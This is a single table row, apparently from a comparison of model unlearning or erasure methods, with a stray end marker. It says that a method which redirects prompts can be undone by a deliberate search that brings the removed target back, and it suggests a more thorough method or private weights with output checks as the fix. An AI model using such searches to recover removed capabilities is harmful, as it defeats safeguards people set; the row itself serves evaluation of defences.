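| Only a deliberate search brings the target back | Probably none, because the method redirects prompts | Use a more thorough method, or keep the weights private and check the output |
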